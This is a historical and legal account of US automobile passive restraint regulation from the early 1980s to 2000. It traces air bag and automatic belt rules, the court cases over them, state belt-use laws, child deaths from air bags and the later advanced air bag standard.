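NHTSA had also considered a continuous belt, which does not detach but lets out slack in an emergency so that the occupant can climb out. It rejected this belt, like the interlock, as a device that forces people to buckle up. Justice White found no basis for the comparison, because a continuous belt, unlike the interlock, does not stop anyone from driving. In 1978 NHTSA had accepted General Motors' assurance that people could get out of such belts safely, and it had not explained why it now thought otherwise.

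Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three others, dissented only in part. He agreed that the agency had to explain why it had abandoned both air bags and continuous belts, but he thought its reasons for doubting detachable belts were adequate, though "by no means a model". He also wrote that the change seemed to come from the election of a president of another party, which the majority opinion did not mention. He considered this a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to weigh costs and benefits again, as long as it stayed within the law and did not refuse to enforce statutes it disliked.

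### What the ruling demanded

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering air bags or restoring the 1977 rule. Rehnquist noted that the agency could still rescind the whole standard if it gave a rational explanation, and White wrote that the agency could have suspended the requirement while it studied an air bag mandate. An agency did not have to examine every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider air bags because they were already an approved way of meeting the existing standard.

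The ruling requires an agency that withdraws a rule to address the evidence and findings behind it. If the agency says that one method of compliance has failed, it must explain why it is not keeping the others. It must give its reasons when it makes the decision, because reasons its lawyers think of later do not count. A new administration can do all of this and still repeal the rule, but it takes work, and Peck had not considered the most obvious alternative, a rule requiring airbags only.

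The same test applies when an agency issues a rule, and NHTSA had lost cases of that kind too. Mashaw and Harfst argue that by the mid-1980s, defeats in court and pressure from Congress and the Reagan administration had pushed the agency away from writing standards and toward recalls of defective cars. Scholars still dispute whether courts' demands for justification slow rulemaking across government.

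The insurers won too late for car occupants to get passive restraints on schedule. Carmakers had begun to dismantle their passive restraint programmes within hours of the rescission, Mikva noted, and by October 1982 they were telling NHTSA that they could not comply before September 1985. On September 1, 1983, when the last stage of Adams's rule should have taken effect, the department suspended the requirement for another year to give itself time to respond to the Court, according to the Federal Register (1984). It responded with a new rule in July 1984.

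## The 1984 rule: phase-in, credits and state belt-use laws

Elizabeth Dole had become transportation secretary by the time the Supreme Court sent the matter back in June 1983. She could restore the 1977 rule, change it, or repeal it again with better reasons. Carmakers wanted a repeal. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed regulations for the White House, also argued for one and did not think the Court had ruled it out.

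Dole was inclined to believe that air bags worked. James Burnley, who became her deputy, told Albaum that she thought the worst outcome for safety would be a fleet of cars with automatic belts and no air bags, because people could disable the belts so easily. Her staff had come to favor state belt-use laws, which would protect people in old cars as well as new ones. Nearly every state had recently passed a law on child seats, which suggested that belt laws for adults now had a chance, and leaving belt requirements to the states would please the White House.

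When Dole took the plan to President Reagan, a neurosurgeon waited outside in a limousine to explain the medical case but was not needed. She announced the rule on July 11, 1984.

### Phase-in, choice and credit

At its core, the 1984 rule resembled the 1977 one. It set a frontal crash test and let carmakers choose how to meet it. They could use air bags, any kind of automatic belt, or a "passive interior", with padding and structure soft enough to protect someone wearing no restraint. General Motors was working on such an interior. The rule exempted the middle front seat.

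*State of New York v. Elizabeth Dole*, a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court, later set out the reasons Dole gave for not requiring air bags. Air bags would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace. They did little in rollovers and posed problems for small children who were out of position. Some people feared that the bags would go off by accident or that the chemical that inflated them was dangerous. Dole thought most of these fears could be answered, but more easily if worried buyers could choose a car with automatic belts. She also worried that requiring one particular device would discourage the invention of better ones, and doubted whether the law allowed it.

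Adams had phased in his rule by size of car. Dole used a rising share of each company's production:

| Cars built from | Share that must comply | Cars needed, for a maker of 1 million a year | The same, if all have driver air bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | 10% | 100,000 | 66,667 |
| September 1987 | 25% | 250,000 | 166,667 |
| September 1988 | 40% | 400,000 | 266,667 |
| September 1989 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

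The last column reflects the phase-in credit, which counted a car as one and a half cars if it protected its driver automatically by something other than a belt. In the 25 percent year, a company that built a million cars needed 250,000 credited cars. It could fit automatic belts in 250,000 cars or air bags in 166,667. The front passenger in the air-bag cars still needed automatic protection of some kind.

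The credit therefore favored better devices but let manufacturers protect fewer cars. Whether that was a good trade depended on how many people would leave an automatic belt fastened. For the year in which 25 percent of new cars had to comply, NHTSA estimated that air bags in a sixth of new cars would prevent 620 to 1,420 deaths over the lifetime of those cars. Automatic belts in a quarter of new cars would prevent 130 to 250 deaths if 20 percent of people wore them, but 1,260 to 1,880 if 70 percent did. These estimates assumed that an air bag alone cut the risk of death by 20 to 40 percent, which proved too high.

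Even with the credit, air bags were a more expensive way to comply than automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that automatic belts would cost $40 a car in high volume. At that price, putting belts in 250,000 cars would have cost buyers an extra $10 million, while putting full front air bags in 166,667 cars would have cost them about $53 million. Most manufacturers used belts during the phase-in.

### The trapdoor

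The last part of the rule would have ended the whole passive restraint requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed adequate belt-use laws by April 1, 1989. Laws in the 16 largest states would have been enough. Insurers and consumer groups called this clause the "trapdoor".

A state's law counted only if it met a list of conditions, which the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986) sets out. The law had to:

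- make people in the outer front seats wear belts whenever the car moved forward, with exceptions only for medical reasons
- fine each offender at least $25
- allow courts to reduce the damages of a crash victim who had not worn a belt
- come with programmes to encourage compliance and to evaluate the results
- take effect by September 1, 1989

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection; Final Rule* (1984) gives the reason for the clause. Well-enforced belt laws would bring the greatest safety benefits soonest and at almost no extra cost, while a requirement for new cars would take years to reach most cars on the road. The department therefore concluded that passive restraints would be unnecessary if two-thirds of Americans were covered by such laws.

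Its own estimates of deaths prevented each year gave this only partial support:

| Measure | Assumed belt use | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full front air bags in all cars, with ordinary lap belts | 12.5% | 4,410–8,960 |
| Automatic belts in all cars | 20–70% | 520–7,510 |
| Belt-use laws in every state | 40–70% | 2,830–7,510 |
| Belt-use laws covering 67% of people | 40–70% | 1,900–5,030 |

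Belt-use laws covering two-thirds of the population would have saved about as many lives as automatic belts that half the country unhooked, but far fewer than air bags. The case for dropping the passive restraint requirement if enough states passed such laws was therefore much stronger if one expected, as Peck had in 1981, that carmakers would meet the requirement with automatic belts.

Both sides then lobbied state legislatures. Carmakers set up Traffic Safety Now to campaign for belt-use laws. Air bag supporters also wanted belt laws, but not ones that would count toward overturning the federal rule. Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council said the council would lobby for laws worded to show that they were not meant to overturn it. In practice, this meant deliberately writing laws that failed at least one of Dole's conditions.

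States could easily write belt laws that did not meet the federal criteria. New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20, below the required minimum of $25. Illinois barred courts from reducing an unbelted victim's damages. Massachusetts required automatic protection in every car sold in the state if the federal requirement ended. California included a similar provision and added a "poison pill", a clause that would revoke the state's belt law if the department counted it towards cancellation. James Fitzpatrick, the lawyer who argued State Farm's case against the cancellation clause, told Albaum that his firm had brought the idea into the California negotiations.

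New York's law was hard to classify. It came just before Dole's announcement, and she had left room to excuse laws passed before August 1984 that came close enough to the conditions. It set a maximum fine of $50, while the rule required a minimum of $25. IIHS, the insurers' institute, asked the department to declare that the law did not qualify, but the department declined to judge any state's law. Burnley and Diane Steed, who ran NHTSA, said later that they had wanted to let the process play out and get as many belt laws and automatic restraints as possible.

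By September 1986, 20 states with 60 percent of the population had belt-use laws, but only New York's appeared to qualify. New York had about 8 percent of the population, and the states with no law had about 40 percent. Even if all of those states had passed qualifying laws and the department had excused New York, the total would have been 48 percent. Reaching the 67 percent needed to cancel the requirement would have meant amending some existing laws, which legislators had deliberately written not to count toward that total. The April 1, 1989 deadline passed almost unnoticed, and the requirement took full effect that September.

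The country therefore got both belt-use laws and passive restraints, as opponents of the escape clause had wanted from the start. Dole has never said whether she intended this. But the carmakers would hardly have paid for a national campaign for belt-use laws without a chance of escaping the rule, and only New York had passed such a law before Dole offered them that chance.

Many of the state belt-use laws were weak. Of the 25 states that still had one at the end of 1986, after Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed theirs, only eight let police stop a car because someone in it was unbelted. In the others, police needed another reason to stop the car. Albaum traces this to the lobbying by insurers and safety groups. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Dole's conditions did not mention the grounds for a stop. A state could have failed to meet them by setting a $20 fine and still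 let police stop cars for belt violations alone.

### Whether belt-use laws work

The department had little American evidence in 1984, so it relied on a consultants' study of other countries, which suggested that a law requiring belts would at least double their use and might triple it. The Australian state of Victoria was the first to pass such a law, in December 1970, and its road deaths fell by about 13 percent the following year. Ontario followed in January 1976. Belt use there rose from roughly a fifth of drivers to around 70 percent, then fell to about half within months. Road deaths can change from one year to the next for many reasons, so Ontario's figures are better evidence that a law changes what people do, though part of the change wears off.

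IIHS found the same pattern in American states, where belt use jumped after a law took effect and then declined. Use stayed higher where police could stop a car for a belt violation alone and did so vigorously. In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, belt use in the first half of 1986 was 39 percent overall and 46 percent in states with belt laws. Before Dole's rule, NHTSA had estimated belt use at 12.5 percent.

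Belt use kept rising after that. *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*, by Polson, Werth and Enriquez, reports 58 percent use in the first national survey, in 1994, when 47 states had some kind of belt law. The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), is 91.3 percent of adults in front seats. NHTSA also found that use was still higher in states where police can stop a driver just for an unfastened belt than in states with weaker laws or none. Drivers in states that choose strict laws may have been more willing to wear belts to begin with, so the gap probably overstates the effect of allowing these stops.

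NHTSA estimates that wearing a seat belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent. At that rate, belts prevent about 6 percent of deaths when 12.5 percent of people wear them and about 41 percent when 91.3 percent do. An air bag alone prevents 14 percent of driver deaths. People in fatal crashes wear belts less often than average, so the true figures for belts are lower. Even so, the belt laws that resulted from the 1984 rule probably mattered more than the devices it required, although many of those laws were weak.

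### State Farm v. Dole

State Farm and other insurers had sued as soon as the rule appeared, and New York joined them. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case twice because one judge died after the first hearing, and it ruled on September 18, 1986.

The insurers argued that Dole had no power to trade a federal safety standard for state laws. Judge Kenneth Starr, writing for himself and Antonin Scalia, declined to decide the question because courts should not rule on disputes that may never arise. He thought the rescission clause was very unlikely to take effect, and if it did, the insurers could challenge it then. He also rejected the complaint that the clause made it harder to lobby for strict state laws, since a state could protect itself with a provision like California's.

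New York also argued that Dole should have required air bags, belts that did not detach, or both. The court did rule on this claim, and rejected it. Dole had cited surveys in which 10 to 20 percent of people said they would be likely to cut a belt they could not unhook. Such belts would also have forced carmakers to give up the middle front seat. The judges thought the cost of air bags and the public's doubts about them were reason enough not to require them. The 1983 ruling had required the department to consider an air bag mandate, and Dole had considered one at length.

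Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the opinion against Peck's repeal in 1982, dissented on New York's claims. He thought the department had never seriously considered having both belt laws and passive restraints and had dismissed the idea in a single sentence of a fifty-page notice. He pointed out that if 10 to 20 percent of people would cut a fixed belt, the department needed to know how many would unhook a detachable one, and that its own evidence suggested more would. He also argued that Congress had given the department authority over cars and left drivers' behaviour to the states, so Dole could not use a car standard to steer state traffic law.

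Mikva's argument about belts was stronger than the majority's, because the department's numbers favored a different choice. The majority's caution about the trapdoor provision did no harm, since the provision was never triggered. But as a result, no court ever ruled on whether an agency may write a rule that state legislatures can cancel. The Supreme Court declined to hear New York's appeal in 1987.

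### Ford's petition

In October 1984 Ford asked NHTSA to count a car with a driver's air bag and an ordinary belt for the front passenger. The agency agreed in August 1985. Such a car would earn one credit instead of one and a half, and only during the phase-in. From September 1989, every car would need automatic protection for both the driver and the front passenger.

Early in 1986 Roger Maugh, Ford's safety director, told Steed that the company did not have enough engineers to finish a passenger air bag and also redesign every model by that date. Without more time, he said, air bags would disappear, because every manufacturer would fit automatic belts. Ford wanted the one-car credit to continue beyond the phase-in. Steed feared that agreeing would look like a retreat from the rule, and suggested that Maugh talk to the insurers' institute.

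This was unusual, since the insurers had been fighting the carmakers over air bags for 15 years. Brian O'Neill, the institute's new president, was sympathetic. Helen Petrauskas, Maugh's superior at Ford, promised the institute's board very large numbers of cars with driver's air bags if NHTSA agreed. The board, which included Albaum, backed her.

Ford filed its petition on June 11, 1986. It listed the remaining problems with passenger air bags, such as an igniter that had to work in the cold and the design of the door the bag bursts through. The most important was the danger to people out of position, especially children. Ford said it would "in all likelihood" put driver's air bags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year if NHTSA agreed. The institute supported the petition but wanted the credit to end after the 1993 model year.

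Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety were almost the only opponents. They believed Ford could afford the engineering and was exaggerating the passenger-side difficulties just to save money. They had reason to be suspicious after more than a decade of broken plans for air bags, but passenger-side air bags did endanger children.

By the time NHTSA granted the extension on March 25, 1987, General Motors had told the agency it would build half a million cars with driver's air bags by the 1990 model year, and Chrysler planned to make them standard on most of its models. The extension ran until September 1, 1993. The extended rule was less demanding than Dole's original but led to more air bags. The original credit rewarded air bags during three years when manufacturers could meet their quotas more cheaply with belts. The extension let them install air bags on the driver's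 side, where they were ready to, and keep the ordinary passenger belt that customers already knew.

### Buyers choose the air bag

At first it was unclear whether people would want automatic restraints. In an early 1986 NHTSA survey, more than 90 percent of people had heard of air bags and most thought well of them, but only a third would pay as much for one as for a car stereo. Only 40 percent had heard of automatic belts, and 60 percent preferred ordinary belts.

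Ford offered a driver's air bag on two 1986 compacts, the Tempo and the Mercury Topaz, for $815. By February 1987 it had sold 749 of these cars. Dealers had to order them specially and seemed reluctant to do so. Donald Petersen, Ford's chief executive, wrote to every dealer, and in May the company temporarily cut the price to $295. General Motors had a very similar experience in 1974, also with reluctant dealers, but Ford now had a federal deadline and could not simply drop the product.

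The turning point came when carmakers stopped selling air bags as an option. In May 1988 Lee Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon in 1971 about the cost of safety rules and by then headed Chrysler, announced that they would be standard equipment. Chrysler's advertisements asked who said you couldn't teach an old dog new tricks. Ford followed a month later.

On March 12, 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons with air bags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, though one had not been wearing a belt, and Chrysler built a television campaign on the crash. Petrauskas thought news reports of this kind did more to create demand than anything the companies did. They certainly did more than statistics, since NHTSA and the insurers' data institute had both reported in the autumn of 1988 that air bags made no real difference to what insurers paid out for injuries.

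About 500,000 new cars had driver's air bags in the 1989 model year, and 2.3 million, or 27 percent, had them in 1990. By 1994, 91 percent of car models had driver's air bags, and 63 percent also had passenger air bags. General Motors, which had sold air bags 20 years earlier, was falling behind its competitors because too few of its cars had both.

The automatic belts were unpopular. General Motors and Chrysler mostly used detachable ones, and IIHS found that people were much less likely to wear these than the motorised belts in Fords, Toyotas and Nissans, which ran along a track in the door frame. Ford's motorised belts added $150 to the cost of a car. NHTSA estimated that a driver's air bag made in large numbers would cost $220, so a company that wanted a belt people would wear could install an air bag for not much more.

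In Albaum's reading, the air bag prevailed because of market forces, helped by the rule. Buyers in 1990 did not have the kind of free choice General Motors offered in 1974, though, because the rule had removed the cheapest option, a new car with neither device, and left them to choose between the two. Air bags also spread quickly in Europe in the 1990s without any government requiring them, but Albaum attributes that demand largely to good reports from the United States.

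### Geier and Williamson

The free choice of devices had a legal consequence that drew little attention in 1984. People hurt in cars without air bags began to sue the makers, arguing that the cars were defective. Whether they could sue depended on two clauses of the 1966 Act. One displaces state safety standards unless they are identical to the federal one. Under the other, complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law that governs most injury suits.

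One of these plaintiffs, Patricia Wood, was riding unbelted in a 1976 Chevrolet Blazer when it hit a tree in 1981, and the crash left her quadriplegic. The Supreme Court asked the government for its view, and the Justice Department's *Patricia M. Wood v. General Motors Corporation* distinguished the 1984 rule from most federal standards, which are minimums that a maker can meet in several ways. Barring suits over a maker's choice among those ways would make every company that met the minimum immune, and Congress had said that meeting it should not bring immunity. The department considered the 1984 rule different because Dole had decided that a mixture of devices was itself good for safety. The mixture would win public acceptance, encourage new inventions and give the agency data to compare. Large damages for every car without an air bag would push makers to put one in every car, which would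 end the mixture.

The Supreme Court adopted much the same reasoning in 2000, in *Geier v. American Honda*. Alexis Geier had been injured in a 1987 Honda that had no air bag, and sued under the law of the District of Columbia. The Court held by five votes to four that federal law pre-empted, or displaced, the state rule on which the suit relied, according to the Federalist Society's summary. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *5 Breyer Opinions in Auto, Trucking Preemption Battles* (2022), was that a duty to fit air bags would have stood in the way of the "variety and mix of devices" that the rule was meant to encourage. The duty would also have applied to all of Honda's 1987 cars sold in the District, when the rule required passive restraints of any kind in only 10 percent of a maker's fleet.

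The 10 percent was a minimum, and Dole gave extra credit for air bags because she wanted more of them, but she wanted them introduced gradually. She had considered requiring an air bag in every car and rejected the idea, partly because she feared a public backlash. A verdict that any 1987 car without one was defective would have imposed the requirement she rejected. The lawsuit therefore does seem to conflict with the 1984 rule, even though it pushed carmakers in the direction she wanted. By 2000, however, new cars no longer came with the mixture of restraints that the ruling protected.

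Eleven years later the Court showed how narrow the ruling was. In 2002, another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Her family argued that the seat should have had a lap-and-shoulder belt. A 1989 version of Standard 208 required those belts in rear seats beside the doors but let makers install either kind in the inner seats. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Court says Mazda can be sued over seat-belt death* reports that Mazda argued the lawsuit would take that choice away, as the suit in *Geier* would have.

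In the Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America*, Breyer wrote that giving manufacturers a choice of belts was not a significant objective of the rule, so the rule did not block the suit. The department had not wanted a mixture of belts in aisle seats, and had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that better belts there would be worth their cost. Breyer reasoned that if such a judgement were enough to block lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum standard would become a maximum. No justice dissented, and SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* describes the decision as trimming the protection that *Geier* had given manufacturers.

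A carmaker's immunity thus depended on the reasons the agency had recorded when it wrote the rule, which in Mazda's case were in a 1989 notice. The department later changed its position, and in 2007 it required lap-and-shoulder belts in the inner rear seats too.

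## The air bag requirement of 1991 and the deaths of children

When Congress required air bags in December 1991, carmakers were already fitting them because buyers preferred them to automatic belts. But the 1984 rule let manufacturers choose the device, and it did not cover pickups, vans and utility vehicles, which made up about a third of new sales in the late 1980s. NHTSA was about to extend the rule to these light trucks, while still allowing detachable belts, when four senators introduced a bill to require air bags in both cars and light trucks. One of the four was Brock Adams of Washington State, who had issued the 1977 rule as Transportation Secretary.

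The bill drew little debate, according to Albaum. Joan Claybrook testified for it, and the insurers took no position. The carmakers' trade association accepted the aim but objected that the bill required a specific device instead of a result. It also asked for more time and got some. President George H. W. Bush signed the requirement on December 18, 1991, as part of a transport funding law, the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act. The law required air bags for the driver and front passenger, along with ordinary lap-and-shoulder belts, in every new car by the 1998 model year and every new light truck by the 1999 model year.

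By 1995, 90 percent of new cars already had driver and passenger air bags. The law made more difference to light trucks, since only 18 percent of new ones had a passenger bag that year.

Congress required air bags but did not specify their design. The 1993 rule that carried out the law kept the 30 mph crash test and let manufacturers decide the rest, including how hard the bag inflated, at what crash speed it deployed, and whether a sensor could switch it off. Manufacturers could use that freedom to protect children, but the test did not require them to.

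### A bag built for an unbelted man

In the test, a car hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph with dummies the size of an average man in the front seats, belted in one series of crashes and unbelted in another. The bag has to be in place before an unbelted man reaches the dashboard, and firm enough to stop him, so it bursts out of its housing very fast, with the most force at the start. The dummies sat at a normal distance from the bag, so the test did not measure what the bag did to somebody right in front of it.

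NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) describes two ways an air bag can kill at close range. The cover can strike the person as it breaks open, or the fabric can wrap around the head and then snap outward into its full shape. By April 2000 the agency had confirmed 92 child deaths from air bags. All of the children were very close to the instrument panel when the bag went off. Eighteen were infants in rear-facing seats, which put a baby's head next to the bag. Most of the others were between one and seven, were unbelted or wearing the belt wrongly, and slid forward when the driver braked.

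The crashes were often minor. Bags generally inflated in collisions of about 10 mph or more, and most of the people killed by the bags would probably have survived if the bags had not inflated. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California died in a Toyota Camry whose speed changed by less than 10 mph in the crash. Her rear-facing seat and the belts had been used correctly.

Adults died in the same way, though less often. By April 2000, air bags had killed 60 drivers, only 18 of whom were definitely wearing a lap-and-shoulder belt properly. Some were short women who sat close to the wheel. NHTSA advised keeping at least 10 inches between the breastbone and the bag.

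The test explains why the bags were strong, but it did not require them to be equally strong in a mild crash. A bag with a two-stage inflator, which fills more gently at low speed, could have passed. European carmakers, who had no such rule, often fitted bags 30 to 50 percent smaller, and small studies of European crashes found none of the serious injuries seen in America. That comparison is only suggestive, because most people in northern Europe wore belts and so stayed in their seats when the driver braked.

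### Warnings before the deaths

Carmakers had warned of this kind of accident since 1969. General Motors' baboon experiments in 1972 provided evidence of the same danger, and Ford raised the risk to children in 1981 and again in its 1986 petition.

In 1981 Minicars, a NHTSA contractor, reported that it had built and tested two-stage inflators and other devices to keep passenger bags from harming children who were out of position. In the 1984 rule the Transportation Department conceded that it could not say for certain "that air bags will never cause injury or death to a child", and it gave the lack of experience with remedies as one reason for not requiring air bags. The department's analysis listed several remedies, including sensors that detect an occupant's size or position, but the rule did not require or encourage any. A year later NHTSA told petitioners that technical solutions were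 available, but carmakers mostly did not begin to install them until the late 1990s.

When arguing against air bag rules, the carmakers had warned of the danger to children, but more than once they had weakened the warning by adding that they could solve the problem. By 1992 they were selling air bags, and they asked NHTSA to require a label saying that a bag could cause "serious or even fatal injury" to someone close to the steering wheel. IIHS opposed the label, partly on the grounds that sitting close was dangerous in any crash.

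The credit for cars with only a driver's bag expired in September 1993. Passenger bags were selling well, and no manufacturer withheld them because of the danger to children, although automatic belts were still a legal alternative on the passenger side. That year, NHTSA confirmed the first death of a child from an air bag.

The 1991 law is not the main explanation for the deaths. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 184 children killed by passenger air bags, including one case still under investigation. Of these, 129 were riding in vehicles of model years 1992 to 1996, before the law required any vehicle to have an air bag. Manufacturers had installed those bags under the 1984 rule and because customers wanted them.

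### Deaths and lives saved

NHTSA investigated deaths in minor and moderate crashes individually and counted only those it could confirm the air bag caused. It estimated how many lives air bags saved by comparing front-seat deaths in vehicles with and without them. The figures for 1996 come from NHTSA's position at the time, and the later ones from its 2000 rule and its 2009 count.

| Up to | Children killed | Drivers killed | Adult passengers killed | Lives saved (estimate) | Of which passengers |
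|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 31 | 19 | 1 | 1,664 | 164 |
| April 2000 | 92 | 60 | 6 | 5,303 | 807 |
| January 2009 | 191 | 92 | 13 | 28,244 | 5,117 |

Air bags have saved far more people than they have killed, but at first almost all the benefit went to drivers. By November 1996, passenger air bags had saved about five people for each one they killed. The ratio rose to about eight to one by 2000 and 26 to one by 2009.

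The people saved by passenger air bags were mostly adults and teenagers. An NHTSA evaluation released in October 1996 found that the bags cut deaths in frontal crashes by about 18 percent among passengers aged 13 and over. It also estimated that they raised the risk of death for younger children by 13.5 percent, a figure the agency left out of its press release.

Albaum gives the number of children killed by January 2004 as 41, which must be a misprint. His own book puts the number at 61 infants and children by June 1998, and the deaths in the 2009 table, sorted by year of crash, total 166 through 2003.

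### Forecast and result

In 1984 NHTSA forecast that an air bag alone would cut the risk of death by 20 to 40 percent, and an air bag with a lap-and-shoulder belt by 45 to 55 percent. By 2001 it had enough crash data to measure the effect on drivers. The bag and belt together cut deaths by 51 percent, as forecast, but the bag alone cut them by 14 percent, far less than forecast.

When a driver has both a belt and an air bag, the belt accounts for most of the reduction in deaths. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1999) put the reduction from an air bag at 14 percent for unbelted drivers and 9 percent for belted ones. Of 100 unbelted drivers who would have died in cars without air bags, 86 would still have died with an air bag alone. A belt alone, which cuts deaths by 45 percent, would have left 55 deaths. Adding an air bag would have prevented 9 percent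 of those, leaving 50.

Much of the shortfall came from crashes in which air bags do little. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* reports that air bags reduced drivers' deaths by 31 percent in purely head-on crashes, which is within the 1984 range. The reduction was 19 percent in all frontal crashes, including angled ones, and 11 percent in all crashes.

NHTSA had turned to air bags because few people wore belts, but air bags proved less than a third as effective as the belts they were meant to replace. This undercut the original argument for them. As more people wore belts, there were also fewer unbelted people for air bags to save. NHTSA estimated in 2000 that air bags in every vehicle would save about 3,200 lives a year if 67 percent of people wore belts, and about 2,400 if 85 percent did. Even the lower figure is a large benefit. But in December 1996 the president of the carmakers'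 association told a House subcommittee that a passive restraint was "an illusion", and by then most safety groups agreed that an air bag was a supplement to a belt.

### Warnings and the back seat

NHTSA began with advice. In December 1991, before any infant had been hurt, it warned parents not to put a rear-facing seat in front of an air bag. Labels on sun visors and child seats followed. In October 1995, after several more deaths, the agency told parents to put all children under 12 in the back whenever possible. Carmakers, suppliers, insurers and safety groups then pledged almost $10 million to a campaign that taught the same rule and lobbied for stricter belt-use laws.

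Warnings did not always change what people did. In a national survey reported by IIHS in February 1996, 75 percent of households knew that a baby in a rear-facing seat was not safe in front of an air bag, yet 23 percent of parents had travelled with an infant seat in the front of their car.

Over several years, though, habits changed a great deal. NHTSA checked where 363,579 children had been sitting in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah:

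| Age | In the front seat, 1995 | In the front seat, 2001 | Change in air bag deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 26% | 8% | down by about two-thirds |
| 4 to 7 | 33% | 19% | down by half |
| 8 to 12 | 39% | 35% | down only a little |

Deaths fell most in the age groups that moved to the back seat most, which is good evidence that the move saved lives. It cannot be the whole explanation, because air bags were also changing during those years.

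### Weaker bags

Manufacturers would need years to redesign the bags to sense a child, but they could quickly remove some of the propellant. However, a weaker bag might fail NHTSA's own test by not stopping an unbelted dummy in a 30 mph barrier crash. In March 1997 the agency let manufacturers use a sled test for unbelted dummies instead. The sled slows the vehicle along a standard curve lasting 125 milliseconds, longer than the stop in a barrier crash, so a softer bag can still protect the dummy.

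NHTSA accepted that this might cause more deaths than it prevented. It argued that preventing the deaths of a significant number of children justified losing the chance to save some unbelted teenagers and adults. Ricardo Martinez, the emergency physician who ran the agency, said later that "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". The agency also feared that the public would turn against air bags if they kept killing children in minor crashes.

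Researchers detected no loss of adult lives from the redesigned bags. A later NHTSA evaluation, using crashes through 2004, found that the risk of death in frontal crashes was 45 percent lower for front-seat children in vehicles with these bags, with no significant change for adults. According to the 2009 count, passenger bags killed 33 children in about 13.7 million vehicles of the 1997 model year and nine in 14.5 million vehicles of the 1998 model year, most of which had weaker bags. The 1997 vehicles had been on the road a year longer, at a time when more children rode in front, but that can hardly account for the whole difference.

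### Switches

In January 1997 NHTSA proposed to let owners have their air bags disconnected. Most members of the public who wrote in supported the proposal. Nearly every organised group opposed it, and the heads of the big carmakers and insurers signed a joint letter of protest. The exceptions were Jim Hall, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, and Brian O'Neill of IIHS. Both thought that very few people would benefit from disconnection, but feared that if owners had no such option, the pressure to repeal the air bag requirement would become overwhelming.

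The final rule, issued in November 1997, allowed owners to have an on-off switch installed instead of having the air bag disconnected, but only after NHTSA approved their request. Owners had to show that someone in the vehicle belonged to a group at risk, such as children who could not ride in the back or drivers who could not sit at least 10 inches from the wheel.

By late October 1999 NHTSA had authorised 57,183 air bag switches and knew of 11,195 installations, in a country with more than 75 million vehicles with air bags. Installations were low partly because many dealers refused the work for fear of lawsuits. In July 1998 NHTSA could list only 19 willing businesses in California and one in Alabama. But demand was also weak. In an IIHS survey, 16 percent of drivers said they would pay for a switch for their own bag and 23 percent for the passenger's. After interviewers described the benefits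 of air bags and simple ways to avoid the risks, the shares who wanted one fell to 12 and 16 percent.

### The advanced air bag rule

Congress ordered the permanent solution in June 1998, telling NHTSA to improve protection for people of all sizes, belted and unbelted, while minimising the harm that air bags did. The tests had used only a dummy of an average-sized man, and the rule of May 2000 added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old.

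Manufacturers could protect young children in either of two ways. The vehicle could detect the child, usually by weight, and keep the air bag from inflating. NHTSA tests this with child dummies on the front seat, some in child seats and others unrestrained and sitting, kneeling, standing or lying down. Alternatively, the bag could inflate gently enough to be safe at close range. NHTSA tests this by placing a child dummy against the instrument panel and firing the bag. On the driver's side, it places a dummy the size of a small woman against the steering wheel.

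The requirements applied to a rising share of new vehicles from September 2003. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child's death from an air bag in a vehicle of model year 2004 or later. Total deaths from air bags fell from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008, and the agency stopped publishing regular counts. A later NHTSA evaluation found no evidence that the advanced bags put people at higher risk in frontal crashes than the weaker ones they replaced.

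### Thirty miles per hour or twenty-five

The dispute over the 2000 rule divided people who had campaigned together for air bags. NHTSA wanted to drop the sled test, which it considered unrealistic, and return to a barrier crash with unbelted dummies, so it had to choose a top speed for the test. A crash at 30 mph involves 44 percent more energy than one at 25 mph, so the higher speed calls for a stronger bag.

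Claybrook's group, Public Citizen, wanted a 30 mph test, as did the Center for Auto Safety and Parents for Safer Air Bags, a group founded by parents of children killed by air bags. They argued that a lower speed would sacrifice unbelted adults, whom Congress had told NHTSA to protect, and that the deaths were the fault of crude bags, not the test speed. They wanted inflators with more than one level of force, and bags that did not inflate in crashes below 15 mph. If the 30 mph test had caused the deaths, they said, manufacturers should recall every vehicle built to pass it.

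IIHS, the National Safety Council, the National Transportation Safety Board and the carmakers wanted 25 mph. They expected the higher speed to bring back the powerful bags that had killed children. IIHS studied deaths in severe crashes and concluded that people died because they were thrown out of the vehicle or its structure caved in on them, and seldom because the bag was too weak.

The underlying disagreement was about whom to protect first. In 1998 the industry and IIHS had said that reducing harm to children and belted occupants had priority, and that protection for unbelted occupants should improve only as far as that allowed. The consumer groups did not accept that engineers had to choose. They were right that better inflators and sensors could achieve much of both goals, and the 2000 rule pushed manufacturers towards that technology. On the test speed, the later evidence favours IIHS,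 since neither the weaker bags nor the advanced ones produced the rise in adult deaths that the other side had predicted.

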